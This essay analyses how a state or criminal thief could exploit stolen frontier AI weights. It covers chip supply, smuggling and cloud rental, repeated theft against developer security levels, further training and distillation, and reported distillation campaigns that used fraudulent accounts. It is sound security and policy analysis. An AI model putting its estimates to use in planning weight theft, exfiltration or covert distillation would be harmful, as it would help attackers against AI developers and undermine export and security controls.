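A one-off delivery could matter more than the usual monthly flow. If the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong exist and Beijing lets them into the mainland, a quarter of them would give the agency 150,000 H100e. Gathering the rest would then take about 3.5 months instead of 8.8, not counting the time to move and install the chips.

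The performance of Huawei's chips is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware places the Ascend 950PR between the H100 and the H200, but Epoch AI counts it as half an H100. The higher rating probably reflects 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't support directly. If every 950 counted as a full H100, r would rise to about 158,000 a month, well within the table's range.

Memory speed may be a better measure for tasks with long outputs. By that measure, Epoch AI estimates that the Huawei chips made with Chinese high-bandwidth memory will be equivalent to 300,000 H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028. The 2028 figure is about 233,000 a month, more than twice the present r. New chips could therefore matter much more for a theft in 2028, although frontier models may also need more chips by then.

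#### The setup time

Six months of setup reduces the work done by as much as starting with no existing stock of chips. A delay of roughly that length might occur if the thief had the weights but not the code, and the chips sat idle while engineers worked out how to run the model.

### A state with no chip factories

A smaller state has to import or rent all its new chips. Suppose the government of a country with 36,000 H100e, the figure used earlier for Russia, diverts 10% of them, or 3,600, to the stolen model. Suppose it also buys 2,000 H100s a month from smugglers and uses them all for the model.

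Known smuggling cases suggest that getting 2,000 chips a month is possible but hard to keep up. Epoch AI's study of smuggling lists one case of about 5,600 H100s, worth $140 million, and another of about 10,000, worth $250 million. Two thousand a month is 24,000 a year, more than twice the larger case. Big orders also attract attention. One broker's order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company was large enough that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the site.

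| Load | H100e needed | Months to get the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 agents, 5 million tokens a day each | 4,800 | 0.6 |
| Chat, 10 million users | 9,300 | 2.9 |
| 1 million agents, 5 million tokens a day each | 48,000 | 22 |
| 10 million agents, 5 million tokens a day each | 480,000 | 238 |

This state could equip its ministries or intelligence services with 100,000 agents almost as soon as the model worked. It could also offer a chat service to 10 million people before a four-month lead ended. But deploying a million agents would take nearly two years, and 10 million would take about 20 years. Even if it diverted half of its existing chips instead of a tenth, deploying a million agents would still take 15 months.

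New chips matter more to this state than to China. If the lead lasts longer than 3.6 months, they contribute more than the chips the state already had. Over an eight-month lead, not counting setup, new chips would provide 64,000 chip-months, compared with 29,000 from the existing ones. Stopping smuggled shipments after a theft would therefore cut this state's use of the model by about two-thirds, while stopping every new chip, smuggled or Chinese-made, would cut the Chinese agency's use by about one-third.

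Renting chips could shorten the wait a lot. King estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 can be rented, though other customers are already using many of them. A million agents would need about 0.5% of the rentable capacity. At $3 an hour for each B200, the state would pay about $42 million a month. It could start as soon as it had a contract and a working copy of the model.

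The American rule of November 2026 would make it difficult for Russia or Iran, which are under US arms embargoes, to rent the chips. Most other states could rent them legally, though the cloud company might still find the stolen weights.

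## Can a thief make the lead last by stealing again or by training on the stolen model?

The timing argument assumes that the thief steals only once and never improves the model. A thief who could copy each new release, or improve the stolen model, would have much longer to gather chips.

### Stealing each new release

A thief who copies a newer model can load it onto the chips that ran the old one. If the time between thefts is no longer than the useful lead, the thief always has a better model than the open-weight ones. That takes three thefts a year if the lead is four months, and a little under two if it is seven months.

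Repeated theft would let the Chinese agency that starts with 230,000 H100e and adds about 28,000 a month get much more work from stolen models. With one theft, a four-month lead and two months of setup, it gets about 630,000 chip-months. If it stole a new model every four months for a year, it would get 4.28 million chip-months if it could reuse its software each time, or about 2.6 million if every model took two months to set up. The fleet for 10 million agents, which takes 8.8 months to build, would be ready in time to run the third stolen model.

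Whether a thief could realistically steal again depends on how well developers protect their models after the first theft. AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, includes only one successful theft. In the scenario, China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power and is falling behind in software, so it steals the weights of Agent-2, the best model of the fictional American company OpenBrain.

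In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) explains the scenario's security assumptions using an adapted version of RAND's five security levels. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker a company can stop, meaning that it has a 95% chance of preventing that attacker from stealing the weights in under two months. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 5 covers top-priority operations by the most capable states, with budgets of up to $1 billion. Dean expects the US government to discover the theft of Agent-2 within a month and help OpenBrain improve its security, but still expects the move from level 3 to level 5 to take about 12 months.

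At the recent pace of one release every two months, a developer would release about six models in that time. The thief might not get any of them, because partial security measures help long before a company reaches level 5. In the scenario, OpenBrain soon limits how fast data can leave its data centres, so copying the next model would take more than three months. If a thief started copying a model on the day of its release and took three months, a four-month lead would shrink to one month and a seven-month lead to four.

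One of the scenario's authors later recalled that the choice between one theft and several was a toss-up. The scenario includes one theft, partly because OpenBrain could make a second much harder without giving up much. China was also only two or three months behind after the first theft, so it had less to gain from another.

A researcher who commented on the scenario before its release thinks China would probably have stolen at least one of the two later models as well. He expects frontier models to be smaller than the scenario assumes, which would make limits on outgoing data less effective. The essay *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* also predicts more than one theft, on the grounds that security will become good enough only around the time AI is far beyond human ability.

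Nobody can test these judgements against a record of known thefts. But a thief who deploys a stolen model widely is more likely to be discovered, which would probably make the next theft harder. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from AI Futures Project, the White House responds to a conspicuous theft by adding military and intelligence staff to the companies' security teams. A thief who hopes to steal again therefore has a reason to use the first model quietly, on fewer chips.

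### Improving the stolen model

A thief with capable AI researchers could also keep training the stolen model. In the later scenario, a Chinese company called DeepCent trains the stolen Agent-2 further for particular purposes and prepares to release it under its own name.

Further training extends the lead because open-weight developers then have to catch up with a model that is still improving:

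extended lead = L ÷ (1 − g)

L is how long the lead would last if the thief didn't improve the model, and g is the thief's rate of improvement as a fraction of the open-weight developers' rate. If L is six months and g is one half, the lead lasts 12 months. If g is 1, meaning the thief keeps pace with the open-weight developers, the lead never ends.

Even modest progress could therefore help the agency keep its lead. To stay ahead for the 8.8 months it takes to build the fleet for 10 million agents, the agency would need to improve the model about a third as fast as open-weight developers improve theirs if the original lead was six months, or just over half as fast if it was four. The fleet of 1.2 million H100e takes 34 months to build, so to stay ahead that long the agency would need to improve the model more than four-fifths as fast.

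No one has measured g for a stolen model. The weights contain what the model learned, but they reveal little about the training data, the practice tasks or the experiments that failed. Lohn treats weights, algorithms and the unwritten knowledge needed for training as separate things to steal. He told the commission that China benefited in the past from stealing blueprints, but that the knowledge that turns blueprints into working systems is more useful.

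A state may be able to steal some of that knowledge too. Dean thinks research secrets are much harder to protect than weights, because the most important insights from a month of work might fit in a few kilobytes and about 1,000 employees know many of them. Lohn adds that companies are writing down more of their know-how so that AI agents can use it, which also makes it easier to copy.

China has companies that already train models close to the frontier, so a Chinese state agency could probably make useful improvements to a stolen model if it enlisted them. That would take the companies' researchers away from their own models, though. A criminal group, or a state with no AI industry, would struggle to improve the model at all.

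### Using the stolen model as a teacher

Instead of changing the stolen model, a thief can distil it by using it as a "teacher" to train another model, the "student". CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how a stronger model can write problems and solutions for the student to learn from, set out its reasoning step by step for the student to imitate, and remove errors from other training data.

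The stolen model can also grade the student's attempts at hard tasks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, so it requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether a large piece of software still works after a rewrite takes a capable model. Each improvement makes the next one easier, because a better student can solve harder problems and learn from them.

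Having the weights would make the stolen model more useful for training a new one than a model the thief could only reach through an ordinary account. American developers hide much of their models' reasoning from users, but the thief could read all of it. The thief could also see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which provides more information for training than the chosen token alone. No company could cut off the thief's access by closing an account.

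The student could be a smaller model that needs fewer chips. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek R1 with smaller models that learned from its outputs:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA (advanced science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
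| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter student does about 2.6 times less computation per token than R1. A similar reduction for a model like Kimi K3 would cut the number of chips needed to run 10 million agents from 480,000 H100e to about 180,000, which the agency would have on the first day. But that student scored 12 points below R1 on GPQA. If a thief's student lost that much ability, it might be no better than the best open-weight model, and the thief would have no reason to deploy it.

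Other examples are more encouraging for the thief. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse, however, on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from such cases that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for broad abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

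A model trained only to imitate the stolen one will rarely surpass it, so it will usually go out of date no later than the stolen model does. Epoch AI similarly argues that learning from a rival's model mainly helps companies catch up, and that overtaking the rival requires innovations of their own. Distillation therefore helps the thief more by reducing the number of chips needed than by extending the lead. To get further ahead, the thief would have to combine distillation with large-scale reinforcement learning.

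### Using it for research

The stolen model could also help the thief's own researchers. If it makes them m times as fast as they would be with the best model they could otherwise run, and the lead lasts L months, then:

extra progress = (m − 1) × L

With a six-month lead, a 20% research speed-up gives the thief just over a month of extra progress, and a 50% speed-up gives three months. Banerjee imagines a model that makes researchers five times as productive, which would give two years if their whole research process sped up that much. The thief keeps the researchers' discoveries even after the model is out of date.

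There is some evidence that Chinese companies already use American models this way. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal model-development systems and reinforcement learning environments, and to research new model designs. CNAS reports that the Chinese company MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. Neither example shows how much time the companies saved.

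Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the speed-up in research from using AI at leading AI companies was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. It also found that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. AI agents can design experiments and write the code, but a thief short of chips would still have to wait for the results, so the thief's research could speed up much less than the agents' productivity suggests.

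### Learning from American models without stealing them

Companies can distil a model without its weights by using it through ordinary accounts. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

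The reported scale of distillation grew quickly. In September, Anthropic said it had identified distillation campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot at the end of September.

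Three US security agencies went further in a joint advisory quoted by CyberScoop, describing distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI development strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

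The number of exchanges shows how hard companies tried, but not how much their models improved. CNAS says that measuring the improvement properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders can't do this because they have neither the companies' starting models nor their data. Anthropic says that distillation produced significant gains in its own tests, using fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports tighter export controls, so independent tests would be more convincing.

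The rest of the evidence is indirect. In *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, Stan (2026) reports that ByteDance's founder barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. This suggests that he thought the method worked. But a White House memo quoted in Defense One (2026) states that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

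Comparing American and Chinese models doesn't settle the question either. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) estimates from a chart of ECI scores that the gap between them narrowed from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. The US agencies allege that distillation had begun by late 2024. If it had, it didn't stop the gap from widening, but the gap might have widened more without it. SCSP also cautions that benchmark scores can't separate Chinese companies' own progress from their gains through distillation.

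If distillation through ordinary accounts works even moderately well, stealing the weights of a released model is worth less. A Chinese company can get some of the model's ability without breaking into anything, and the teacher model runs on American companies' chips instead of the Chinese company's. Distillation also helps open-weight developers catch up sooner, which shortens the useful lead of any stolen model.

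This could change if developers close off access. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic said in October its new safeguards had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. If that lasts and other developers do the same, open-weight models will probably take longer to catch up and stolen weights will become more valuable. Restricting access altogether seems even more effective. Anthropic hadn't seen any attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't available to the general public.

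### How many chips these uses take

The alleged campaigns also suggest how much text a thief might want from a stolen model. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek R1 needs only about 4 billion tokens.

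In early 2025, DeepSeek's service generated about 1,850 output tokens a second per chip. A stolen model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3 might generate about 660. At that rate, generating even 3.8 trillion tokens in a month would take about 2,200 H100e, or 1% of the agency's starting fleet.

The compute needed for training can be estimated in a similar way, at roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. The table assumes that an H100 reaches 40% of its peak 16-bit speed.

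| Task | H100e needed for one month |
|---|---|
| Generate 4 billion tokens, enough to distil DeepSeek R1 | 2 |
| Generate 400 billion tokens, the high estimate for the first three campaigns | 230 |
| Generate 3.8 trillion tokens, the high estimate for Alibaba's campaign | 2,200 |
| Train a model like Kimi K3 on 400 billion tokens | 240 |
| Run 100,000 research agents, 5 million tokens a day each | 4,800 |
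| Repeat all of DeepSeek R1's training (Epoch AI's estimate) | 3,900 |
| Repeat all of OpenAI o1's training (Epoch AI's speculative estimate) | 39,000 |

The agency could do everything in the first five rows at once with about 3% of its 230,000 H100e. Even a smaller state with 3,600 H100e could generate the training data and train a student on it, though it would have to run fewer research agents. Setup would also be quicker than for wide deployment, because these tasks need a few hundred or a few thousand chips and don't have to serve millions of users efficiently. A chip shortage therefore does little to stop a thief from using a stolen model to generate training data or help with research before a lead of four to seven months runs out.

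R1 and o1 are old models, and a new frontier model would cost more to train. CNAS cites a projection by Epoch AI that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At $3 an hour for a B200, $1 billion would rent roughly 1 million H100e for a month. That is more computing than the agency could do with the stolen model in a four-month lead. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of the length of a new run, so much of the lead would be over before the new model was ready.

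Training would compete with deployment, especially for the best chips. Cunningham estimates that Huawei's chips are much further behind Nvidia's in training than in inference, so the agency would probably train on Nvidia chips and serve the model on Huawei's. This gap matters less for large-scale reinforcement learning, because much of the work is generating attempts at a task, which is inference. CNAS argues that export controls still matter because they limit how much computing power Chinese companies have for training on distilled data and deploying the resulting models.

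The first two premises of the timing argument still hold, except that a smaller model trained on the stolen one may reduce the number of chips needed for wide use. The third premise, that the lead lasts only months, is less certain. It holds for a thief who steals once and can't improve the model, which probably describes most criminal groups and small states. For China, it depends on whether American developers can prevent a second theft and on how quickly Chinese researchers could improve a model they didn't build.

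A theft can do lasting damage even if the stolen model is out of date before the thief can deploy it widely. An agency that never managed to run 10 million agents on the stolen model could have used a few thousand chips in the same months to improve its next model.
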